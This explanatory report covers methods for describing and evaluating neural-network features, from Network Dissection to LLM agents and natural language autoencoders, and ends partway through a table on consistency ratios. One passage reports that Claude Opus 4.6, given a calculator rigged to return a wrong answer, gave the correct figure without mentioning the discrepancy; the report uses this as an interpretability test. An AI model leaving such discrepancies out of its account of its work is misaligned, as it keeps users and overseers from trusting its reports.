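# Measuring the Consistency of Natural-Language Explanations of Neural Network Features

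## What is a feature, and what would make its description consistent?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, which are adjusted by training on examples. People don't write the rules the network uses to tell a dog from a cat, and they can't simply read them off the weights. Interpretability research tries to recover these rules. One method is to pick a single number the network computes, find which inputs make it large, and describe it in a few words, such as "fur" or "Arabic script." Several of these descriptions together form an explanation of one decision. For example, the network classified a photograph as "dog" when its numbers for fur, snouts and animal legs were high.

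A natural-language explanation of a feature is useful only if it is accurate. Checking its accuracy involves several comparisons, which can give different results, and researchers have used "consistency" or "agreement" for nearly all of them.

### Numbers inside a network

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them according to its weights, and passes on a new list. Each position in the list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. Many networks set negative values to zero, so a neuron is either inactive or active to some degree.

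Image classifiers often arrange these numbers in grids. A convolutional network tests for the same small pattern at every place in a picture, which gives a grid of activations, called a channel, for each pattern. In *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019) used the classifier CaffeNet, whose last convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions. They reduced each channel to the largest of its 169 values, ignoring where in the picture it occurred. Their explanation for a photograph of a sorrel horse listed three active channels, described as "animal legs," "human legs, animal legs or beige" and "animals, furs or brown."

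A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation at every token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a number, computed from the activations of many neurons in a small language model, that is high almost only on text in Arabic script.

A feature is any single number computed from a neural network's activations that may have a meaning of its own. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as "a scalar function of the input," meaning a rule that turns each input into one number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the term "unit" just as broadly, to include neurons, channels and weighted sums of neurons.

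Other writers use "feature" less consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the level at which to analyze a network. A more troublesome problem, noted in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), is that some writers use the word for a component of the network and others for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. To separate the two meanings, this report uses "feature" for the number in the network and "concept" for the property that an input shows or lacks.

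Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define "feature" more narrowly, as a structure whose activation predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on it. Such structures are worth looking for, but starting from this definition when testing descriptions assumes much of what the test is meant to establish. Under the broad definition, one can ask whether a channel has anything to do with fur and find that it does not.

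### Why one neuron often has several meanings

Some neurons match one concept, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three have in common. Bricken and colleagues report a language-model neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Kuwajima and colleagues show two CaffeNet channels that both respond to furry surfaces, but one also responds to rubber tires and the other to fine cell patterns. Describing either channel as "fur" would be incomplete and would not distinguish it from the other.

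The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats the activations of a layer with *n* neurons as a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a concept as a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. Almost perpendicular directions interfere, meaning that a strong activation along one looks like a faint activation along others. Concepts seldom interfere when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, and in InceptionV1 Olah and colleagues traced a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over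 neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts the next word perfectly in A and has to guess among three words in the other contexts, so the average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

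A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to pull the meanings apart after training. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here x is the list of the layer's activations on some input, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how much of that direction to add. These numbers are the autoencoder's latents, and each of them is a feature. Training is meant to bring the sum close to x, while a penalty on the latents is meant to keep most of them at zero. The dictionary has more latents than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. Ideally, if one neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the autoencoder has a separate latent for each.

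As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so training may not recover a particular set of concepts. There is also no one obviously correct dictionary. Depending on the experimenter's choices, a dictionary might have a single latent for fur or several, for long coats, curly coats and so on. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that one of these divisions must be the true one. The latents also have no names, so someone still has to describe them.

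### A description is a hypothesis

Usually a person or a language model writes the description after looking at the top-activating inputs, those on which the feature is most active. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis about the feature's behavior. If a feature's description is "fur," its activation ought to be high on spaniels, bears and mink coats, and low on frogs and cars. The second half of that prediction matters as much as the first. (Some descriptions concern a feature's effect on the network's output instead, which is a different claim.)

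To test the prediction, researchers record the feature's activation on a collection of inputs called a probing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues compare two columns with one row per input. The first holds the activations, and the second holds the share of raters who see the concept in each input. The better the description, the more closely the columns match. They add that the test should use different inputs from those used to write the description, because reusing them would make the description look better than it is.

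Whether activations can distinguish two features depends on what the probing dataset contains. Olah and colleagues remark that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could have highly correlated activations and still be importantly different features. If the dataset contained only dog photographs, hardly any of them would activate one detector but not the other.

### Five relations under one name

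An imaginary classifier sorts photographs into "dog" and a handful of other classes, and one of its features has the description "fur." The invented numbers below show how the feature might behave on six photographs, with five raters judging whether they see fur in each.

| Photograph | Activation | Raters who see fur | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel on a lawn | 9 | 5 of 5 | dog |
| Hairless terrier | 8 | 0 of 5 | dog |
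| Cat asleep on a car | 7 | 5 of 5 | car |
| Sheep | 6 | 3 of 5 | sheep |
| Brown bear from behind | 0 | 5 of 5 | bear |
| Frog | 0 | 0 of 5 | frog |

The spaniel gives no trouble. The feature is active, the picture shows fur, and fur goes with dogs.

The description "fur" does not match the terrier image, because the feature is active but no fur is visible. It still suits the predicted class, since most dogs have fur, and a rater who saw only the words "fur" and "dog" would find nothing wrong. The cat on the car is the reverse case, because the picture contains fur, but fur is no reason to call anything a car. Kuwajima and colleagues separated these two comparisons from the start, calling the match between descriptions and input physical consistency and the match between descriptions and predicted class logical consistency. They also counted the network's own probability for its predicted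 class as a measure of consistency between input and class, though calculating it involves no description.

Neither comparison shows that the prediction is correct. If a feature described as "fur" had been active for another bear and the network had classified that bear as a dog, the description would have fit both the bear and the class "dog", even though the prediction was wrong.

The bear in the table raises a different problem because it is covered in fur but the feature is inactive. Checking explanations one at a time will miss this, since an explanation lists only the active features and "fur" never appears in the one for the bear. Finding the problem requires comparing the whole activation column with the whole fur column, and here the two match poorly. The pictures suggest that the feature responds to ears instead, which would account for all six rows. The spaniel, the terrier, the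 cat and the sheep all have prominent ears, and the bear has its back to the camera.

A description can also fit a feature's activations well overall but fail on a particular input. Suppose the feature follows fur across ten thousand photographs. It may still be active on a shaggy rug in one of them, where raters see no fur, and this one mismatch will hardly change the overall fit.

Each entry in the third column summarizes the judgments of five raters, who may agree or disagree. All five agree that the description does not fit the terrier. They split on the sheep, presumably over whether wool is fur. Oikarinen and colleagues round such shares to a yes or a no at one half when a score needs it, so three out of five becomes a yes and the result no longer shows the disagreement. Disagreement also need not reduce the fit with the activations. If a feature were half active on exactly the sheep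 and seals on which the raters disagree, the two columns would match well.

Finally, someone might repeat the whole analysis with new photographs, a different person or model writing the descriptions, or a newly trained autoencoder. If every run uses portraits of dogs facing the camera, every run may return the same wrong description, "fur." Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly point out that a feature's recurrence across autoencoders does not by itself validate its meaning. A correct description can also fail to recur. A run on a small batch of cat photographs could return "whiskers" for a feature that follows fur, because nobody could tell from that batch which of the two the feature follows.

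Consistency also depends on what is supposed to stay the same. Latent numbering doesn't carry over to a newly trained autoencoder, so researchers first have to find the old latent's counterpart. Bricken and colleagues did this by looking for the latent with the most similar activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also warns that descriptions may remain similar while their scores vary.

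### Plausible and faithful

The feature in the imaginary classifier follows ears, so the explanation "The network called this a dog because it detected fur" is false, even though it sounds convincing under a picture of a spaniel. In the standard terms, given in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, because nothing about it prompts a reader to doubt it.

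A description can also be faithful but unconvincing. Olah and colleagues describe features in image classifiers that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth, blurry content on the other. These features seem to help find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. "Fine detail beside blur" describes them faithfully, but a rater who saw it in an explanation of why a picture shows a dog might well mark it as irrelevant. Barez and colleagues point out that some of a network's concepts may have no ordinary name. A faithful description of those concepts could be hard to write, let alone make convincing.

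The comparisons above differ in how well they test whether a description is true of the feature. A rater can judge whether "fur" goes with "dog" without running the network, so a high score there is evidence of plausibility and little else. Whether the photograph shows fur is slightly better evidence, since the question only arises if the feature was active. Comparing the description with activations over many inputs, including those where the feature is inactive, is the first of these tests that a false but convincing description has a serious chance of failing.

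A description that passes this test still only tells us when the feature is active. The corrected description, "ears," may match every activation in the probing dataset even if the later layers give the feature almost no weight in deciding on "dog." An explanation that cites "ears" would then be unfaithful to the decision, even though the description is faithful to the feature. Researchers can't observe a network's decision process directly, so they judge faithfulness by proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task or model.

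## How are features given descriptions?

Kuwajima and colleagues had people write descriptions of CaffeNet's channels in several rounds. This is practical for a few hundred channels, but a sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so software now writes most descriptions.

An automatic method needs a record of activations, a source of candidate descriptions and a rule for choosing among the candidates. Each of these limits which descriptions the method can produce. If "whiskers" is not among the candidates, a whisker detector will get some other description. If the record covers only the top-activating inputs, the feature's behavior on other inputs can't affect the description.

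### Single words from annotated images

The first automatic method to become popular used images that people had already annotated. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with annotations for more than a thousand concepts, including scenes, objects, textures and colors. Most of the annotations mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

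Network Dissection describes one channel of a convolutional network at a time. It runs the Broden images through the network and records the channel's grid of activations for each image. It then sets a cutoff that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed, enlarges each grid to the size of its image, and marks the area above the cutoff. If the channel detects wheels, the marked areas should coincide with the areas annotated as wheels. The method measures this overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over the whole dataset. The channel's description is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

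The same calculation works with whole images in place of pixels. Suppose a feature is active on 50 images, 80 images show fur, and 40 images are in both groups. Then 50 + 80 − 40 = 90 images are in at least one group, and the IoU is 40/90, or about 0.44. The 10 images that activate the feature but show no fur lower the score, as do the 40 that show fur but don't activate the feature.

After this example, a threshold of 0.04 looks very low. It is low partly because the marked area is only about 0.5 percent of the dataset. If a concept covers 5 percent of the dataset, even a channel whose marked area lies entirely within the concept can't score much above 0.1. Still, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of channels exceed 0.04 for any concept, even in ResNet, which *Network Dissection* rated the most interpretable of the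 networks it compared.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to describe individual channels. They rotated the activation space of one layer in AlexNet, an image classifier, which replaced the layer's 256 channels with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network's predictions stay the same. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80 percent. Individual channels are therefore much better things to describe than random mixtures, though they may not be the best.

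The descriptions are single words from a fixed list, and adding a word means annotating more images. Broden also merges entries that differ only in position, such as left and right legs. A channel can exceed the threshold for several concepts, but the analysis keeps only the best match, so a polysemantic channel looks simpler than it is. A 2020 extension, Compositional Explanations, searched for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog," but used the same annotations.

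### Phrases from captions, and words without annotations

Some channels need a phrase. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, show one in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Their method, MILAN, starts from the 15 images on which a feature is most active, with the strongly activating regions marked. It then looks for the text *d* with the highest value of

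log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

E stands for the marked regions. The first probability is the probability that a person would write *d* after seeing those regions, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write *d* about any feature. With λ = 1, the formula is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions. It gives higher scores to descriptions that suit this feature and would be unusual for others.

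For example, suppose people who see the grass channel's regions write "animals" with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.06, and that the probabilities across all features are 0.05 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning system would choose "animals" because it is more likely. With λ = 1, "animals" scores ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.7 and "grass near animals" scores ln(0.06/0.001) = 4.1. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 because the full penalty also discourages common words such as "the" and makes the text awkward. With that setting, the longer phrase still scores higher, at −1.4 compared with −1.7.

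Both probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 human descriptions, three for each of about 20,000 features in seven networks. MILAN's output includes phrases that no list of object names would contain, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects." It can also make bad errors, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, or leaving out cupcakes when describing a feature that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. On networks left out of its training, its descriptions resembled human ones more closely than Network Dissection's did. However, the people who wrote the human descriptions had also seen only top-activating regions, so the resemblance doesn't show whether MILAN's descriptions fit a feature's weaker activations.

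In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used CLIP instead of annotations or captions of their own. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on images and the texts that accompany them. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same with a text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. CLIP can therefore score how well any word suits any image.

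CLIP-Dissect takes three inputs: the network under study, a collection of unlabeled images, and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It computes CLIP's score for every image-word pair and records the feature's average activation on each image. It then chooses the word whose scores best match the activations.

The result depends heavily on what "best match" means. Oikarinen and Weng compared four definitions on the final layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one class and the correct description is the class name. Cosine similarity, which compares the two columns across all images, found the right name for 10 percent of neurons on average. A formula related to MILAN's, which gives weight only to the 100 images that activate the neuron most, found it for 77 percent. Ignoring the other images makes sense for an output neuron, whose strongest activations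 should show its class. But a neuron in the middle of the network might have other uses at lower activations, and success on the final layer doesn't rule that out.

Some of CLIP-Dissect's correct descriptions are also hard to check. With a probing dataset that contained no birds, it still produced the right species name for 22 of 59 bird neurons. In one case, it identified heron detectors from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably CLIP detected something these pictures shared with herons, but a person looking through them would have had no reason to accept the description.

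The method is fast. It described five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. But it ignores where in the image a feature is active, and it depends on how well CLIP performs, so it may not work on specialized material such as astronomical images. Its output is also usually a single word, so a feature best described as "grass near animals" may be labeled "pasture," the closest available word.

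### What the strongest activations leave out

Two years later, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the same researchers (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much these methods ignore. They set the activation of each ResNet-50 channel to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the images on which it was most active.

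| Most active images included | Share of all images | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15, as in MILAN | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100, as in CLIP-Dissect | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

Strong activations matter more per image. The top 15 images account for almost nine times their proportional share of the effect. But 15 images are so few that a description could be right about all of them and wrong about nearly everything the channel does. Network Dissection records activations on all of its images, but its cutoff discards 99.5 percent of those activations.

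Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a feature as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The formula predicts an activation of 3 for a picture that clearly shows a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both. For a blurry shape that has a 50% chance of being a dog and no chance of being a cat, it predicts 1.5.

To fit such a formula, their method uses the probability that each concept appears in each image. These probabilities come from either human annotations or SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that judges each concept separately, since one image may show many. A regression then finds the weights that minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual activations across all images set aside for fitting, including those where the feature is inactive. A penalty and a step-by-step search limit the formula to ten concepts.

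The description of one ResNet-50 channel begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. At lower activations the same channel responds to dogs and similar animals, which the older methods missed because no dogs appeared among the top images. On new images, the predictions of SigLIP-based formulas had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of the channels in that layer, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's words and 0.09 for MILAN's phrases. This test favors the formulas, because the regression optimizes almost exactly what the test measures. Even with that advantage, the formulas leave most of the variation unexplained.

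A weighted sum also can't express every pattern. A sum of "grass" and "animal" predicts a moderate activation for a lawn without animals, but the grass channel doesn't respond to such lawns. The formula could describe this channel only if "grass near animals" were already on the list of concepts.

### Language models that read the top examples

A language model can write any phrase it likes, including one with an "except" or an "only when." As Oikarinen and Weng recount in their 2024 paper, OpenAI researchers applied this to the neurons of language models in 2023. They showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts on which a neuron was most active and asked what the excerpts had in common. The model that writes the description is the explainer. (The same researchers had a model predict activations from the description as a way of scoring it.)

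MILAN and the linear method search for the text or weights that maximize a formula. A basic explainer has no such formula and writes whatever its training makes likely after the instructions and excerpts. Any scoring happens afterward. If all five excerpts are advertisements for hotels in Hawaii, "tourism," "Hawaii" and "advertising language" fit equally well, and the explainer has no basis for choosing among them.

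Explainers of this kind remain the usual way to describe SAE latents. In Neuronpedia, a public database of features, some descriptions, such as "currency and exchange rates", come from top-activating text alone. For others, the explainer also received a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the network's output. The list helps when a feature's examples have little in common except what comes next. It can also make the description ambiguous, because the phrase could refer to either the text that activates the feature or the text that the feature promotes.

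### Agents that run their own tests

The newest explainers can go beyond the examples they start with by running experiments on a feature. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI, a language model with tools for running these experiments. For each SAE latent, DAFI writes one text on what activates the latent, a second on what the latent makes the network more likely to write, and a third on how the two are related. If a latent is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely," DAFI might write in the third text that mentions of cats lead to affectionate language.

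The agent starts with a first guess at all three texts and then tests them. To test the description of the input, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and closely related prompts that should not. To test the description of the output, the agent changes the latent's activation at some token, usually the one where the activation was highest, and records which next tokens become more or less likely. If a text fails its test, the agent revises the text or changes the experiment and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

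Liu and colleagues score the input description by taking the harmonic mean of the share of intended prompts that activate the latent and the share of near misses that don't. This mean stays low if either share is low. A description that is right about 95 percent of the intended prompts but only 50 percent of the near misses scores 66 percent, while the ordinary average would be 72.5 percent. The score therefore penalizes an agent for describing a latent as "animals" when the latent responds only to kittens.

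On 100 latents from the language model Gemma 2, DAFI's input descriptions scored 91 percent, compared with 78 percent for SAGE, an earlier agent that also tests and revises its descriptions. DAFI's output descriptions scored 67 percent, compared with 28 percent for a method that describes token changes without revision. These margins probably overstate DAFI's advantage, because it keeps revising until it passes the same kinds of tests that produce the scores. With an unlimited budget, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code scored slightly higher on input descriptions, at 94 percent on 25 latents, but it used 13.3 million tokens per latent, while DAFI used 0.76 million.

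Agents can also reduce the dependence on a fixed probing dataset. One of DAFI's tools puts each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The …" and records the latent's activation. For a single latent, this required 87 percent less text than searching a large corpus, and the input score after revision was only about three points lower. However, the tool could miss a latent that becomes active only after several paragraphs of context. The agent can change the template, but only if it recognizes that context might matter.

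Writing separate descriptions of input and output proved worthwhile. Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents for which both descriptions had passed, and the two differed in meaning for 71 percent of them. One latent is active on the word "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst," with no connection that the agent could establish. Calling it the "progress" latent would mislead readers about its effect, even though the name accurately describes its activations.

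This approach still loses some information because it only checks whether a prompt exceeds an activation threshold. A description may pass without distinguishing a faint response from a strong one, a difference the linear formulas do predict. None of these studies has yet combined the formulas' coverage of the full activation range with the agents' freedom in how they describe a feature, although nothing seems to prevent it.

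### Turning a whole activation into text

All of these methods give one feature a description that should hold for every input. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed systems that translate all of a layer's activations at one token of one input into words. These systems describe x in the sparse autoencoder equation directly, without first splitting it into latents.

The resulting text makes a different kind of claim from a feature description. The feature description "fur" predicts how the feature will respond to a photograph of a mink coat. "The model expects a rhyme with *rabbit*" describes a single moment, so activations on other inputs cannot confirm or refute it. However, such a text can mention combinations and plans that have no latent in any dictionary.

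An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and then add the activations under study at those positions, early in the oracle's own processing:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own list of activations at the placeholder, v is the list under study, and ‖ ‖ denotes length. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so that activations from different sources have a comparable influence. The oracle is trained to answer correctly on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a chatbot has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activations.

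*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle might only use the activations to reconstruct the nearby text and then answer from that text. It could then report that a passage is about cats without revealing anything about how the network processed the passage. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training models on facts about fictional people and then giving them only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favorite food, the oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent before training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles therefore get some information from the activations beyond the nearby text, but most of their answers are wrong, and they seldom express doubt because they were not trained to.

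A question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that avoids this by asking nothing specific. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models: a verbalizer, which receives an activation list h and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and a reconstructor, which estimates h from those paragraphs alone. Training minimizes the average squared distance between h and the estimate. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it recovers h perfectly. Their trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

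This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on passages paired with another model's (Claude Opus 4.5's) guesses about what a language model would be attending to. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the texts then become more informative as reconstruction improves. Rewording the texts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two models were not exchanging a hidden code.

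One experiment also gives causal evidence that the texts can capture something real. The prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it," and the model had to write the second. The verbalizer's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's next line then rhymed on "mouse" or "house."

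But many individual claims are false. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage never mentions. According to figures from the original work quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 was right in 64 percent of its claims about a passage's theme but only 24 percent of its claims about details. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for repeated themes.

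*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also describes a more damaging experiment, on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers replaced the initial guesses with deliberately false ones and then trained the system as usual. The resulting system explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a system that started from sincere guesses. Only 0.7 percent of its claims about the input were true, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal system. Both systems usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal and probably explains why they reconstructed well despite so many false claims. The experiment used one older model and a small dataset, and the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate. Still, the experiment shows that good reconstruction can't establish that a text is true.

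For this reason, researchers still use individual features to check these texts. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the influence of SAE latents on the answer and found that one described as "ends in 91" had outweighed another described as "ends in 92." This confirms the verbalizer's texts only to the extent that the two latents' descriptions are accurate.

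## Do people find that image, description and prediction fit together?

Kuwajima and colleagues tried to measure how well an input, its descriptions and the predicted class fit together, using CaffeNet and paid crowd raters. They had safety-critical uses such as automated driving in mind and deliberately kept the method simple. A second neural network could have written more fluent explanations, but it would have been another black box, and nobody could have told whether its explanations reflected what the classifier did.

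### Choosing which features to list

Max pooling leaves each channel's largest activation, but the resulting 256 numbers aren't directly comparable. The most common value is 0 for channel 94 and 38 for channel 22, so an activation of 38 would be unusual for channel 94 but ordinary for channel 22. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore normalize each activation by the channel's mean and count the feature as active if the result exceeds 2. If normalizing means dividing, which would suit their purpose, a feature is active when it exceeds twice its average. No channel can exceed twice its average on half or more of the images used to compute that average, so the threshold also screens out channels that respond to almost everything.

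The researchers then listed the five most frequently active features for each class. From the roughly 1,300 training images of a class, they took the 100 images with the highest CaffeNet probability for that class and counted how often each feature was active on them. For "ambulance," the five features are channels 84, 177, 234, 239 and 242. The researchers traced the activations back to the images and found that channels 84 and 177 respond to white next to red or orange, 234 to windows, and 239 and 242 to tires.

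The explanation of a new photograph consists of the features that are active now and are also on the list for the predicted class:

eᵢ = aᵢ × qᵢ(y)

Here aᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active on the photograph and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ(y) is 1 if the feature is among the five for the predicted class *y*. If more than three features meet both conditions, the explanation shows the three with the highest normalized activations. Suppose a photograph of an ambulance activates channels 84, 234 and 239, which are among the five for the predicted class, and thirty others that are not. The explanation lists those three channels and leaves out the other thirty, however strongly they activate.

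The list has to be the one for the predicted class, because nobody knows the true class when the network is in use. As a result, an explanation can rarely contain evidence against the prediction. If the network mistakes a bird for a snake, a channel that responds to feathers can't appear in the explanation unless it is one of the five listed for snakes. The explanation may then look more coherent than the activations behind it.

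A feature that is often active for a class might not help the network recognize that class. To check, Kuwajima and colleagues set increasing numbers of channels to zero and measured CaffeNet's accuracy on one sample class, the only class for which they show this test. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the class's frequent features but held up when they removed random ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a broader test on a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. For each class, they removed channels from the last convolutional layer one at a time, each time choosing the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five channels cut a class's accuracy by about 28 percent on average, and removing ten cut it by more than 40 percent, while removing random channels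 made a negligible difference. Because they chose the channels with the largest effect, removing the five most frequent channels would probably reduce accuracy less. Even so, a few channels in this layer can matter a great deal to one class. Removing a single channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent.

Both experiments concern whole classes. They make it reasonable to look for an explanation among these channels, but they don't show that the two or three channels listed for a given photograph determined how the network classified it.

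### Putting the features into words

For each channel, the researchers filled a folder with training images whose explanations would include it, and marked the regions responsible. An annotator then worked through the folders in three steps:

1. In open annotation, the annotator describes every feature freely.
2. In label organization, similar descriptions merge, a description that covers different things splits, and missing ones join the list.
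3. In closed annotation, the annotator goes through the features again and chooses from the list, with as many choices per feature as seem right.

The second and third steps repeat until the descriptions stop changing. This removes accidental differences in wording, so that "furs" on one channel and "furry" on another don't look like two concepts. But the annotator never predicts a channel's activation on new pictures or looks at pictures that don't activate it, so a description can pass every round just by fitting the pictures in its folder.

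When a feature has several descriptions, the explanation joins them with "or." Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017), in *Network Analysis for Explanation*, an earlier workshop version of the work, say they do this because a picture may show any one of the attributes. Their explanation of an ambulance includes "rubber tires or heads of birds" and "faces of black dogs or black square windows." These phrases read oddly, but for a polysemantic channel they are more accurate than "tires" alone would be.

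### Two questions and a probability

The workshop version included only examples that its authors selected and found convincing. For the 2019 study, they recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They reduced ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 32 because few people could tell all 1,000 apart.

For one question, raters saw the picture and the descriptions but not the predicted class: "Is the inference feature relevant to the whole or parts of the input image?" ("Inference feature" is the study's name for a feature listed in the explanation.) The other question was about the descriptions and the class, and raters answered it without seeing the picture. It began, "If an object satisfies the inference feature, is it an object in the class ..."

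Raters chose among "strongly agree," "agree," "disagree" and "strongly disagree," which the researchers merged into agreement and disagreement. A photograph's physical consistency ratio is the share of raters who agreed when asked about the picture, and its logical consistency ratio is the share who agreed when asked about the class. The researchers did not ask raters about the fit between picture and predicted class. They used the probability that CaffeNet gives to its predicted class as the inference consistency ratio.

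| Ratio | Things compared | Source of the number | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | picture and descriptions | 6,400 answers | 0.75 |
| Logical | descriptions and predicted class | 6,400 answers | 0.70 |
| Inference | picture and predicted class | the network's own probability | 0.48 |

The 12,800 tasks come from 32 classes, 10 photographs per class, 20 raters per photograph and two questions, so they cover only 320 photographs. More raters would make the ratio for each photograph more precise, but only more photographs and classes would show whether the averages hold elsewhere.

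Leaving the picture out of one question and the class out of the other was a good decision. A rater who sees a spaniel, the word "dog" and the word "fur" together will probably approve of all three without checking each pair. Raters who weren't shown the class couldn't use it to excuse a description that didn't suit the picture.

The means include photographs that CaffeNet got wrong. When the prediction was correct, most explanations scored high on both ratios. When it was wrong, the ratios spread from low to high and were much less concentrated at the top. This difference is the study's best evidence that the ratings are informative. A habit of agreeing would raise the scores for right and wrong predictions alike, and the people who rated the pictures couldn't have been marking down errors, because they didn't know what the network had predicted. However, the difference may also arise because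 photographs that confuse a network often show small or half-hidden objects, and people may find any description harder to match to them.

### Using the ratios to find faults

Kuwajima and colleagues wanted the ratios to tell developers what to do next. They propose four readings:

| Pattern | Suggested cause | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
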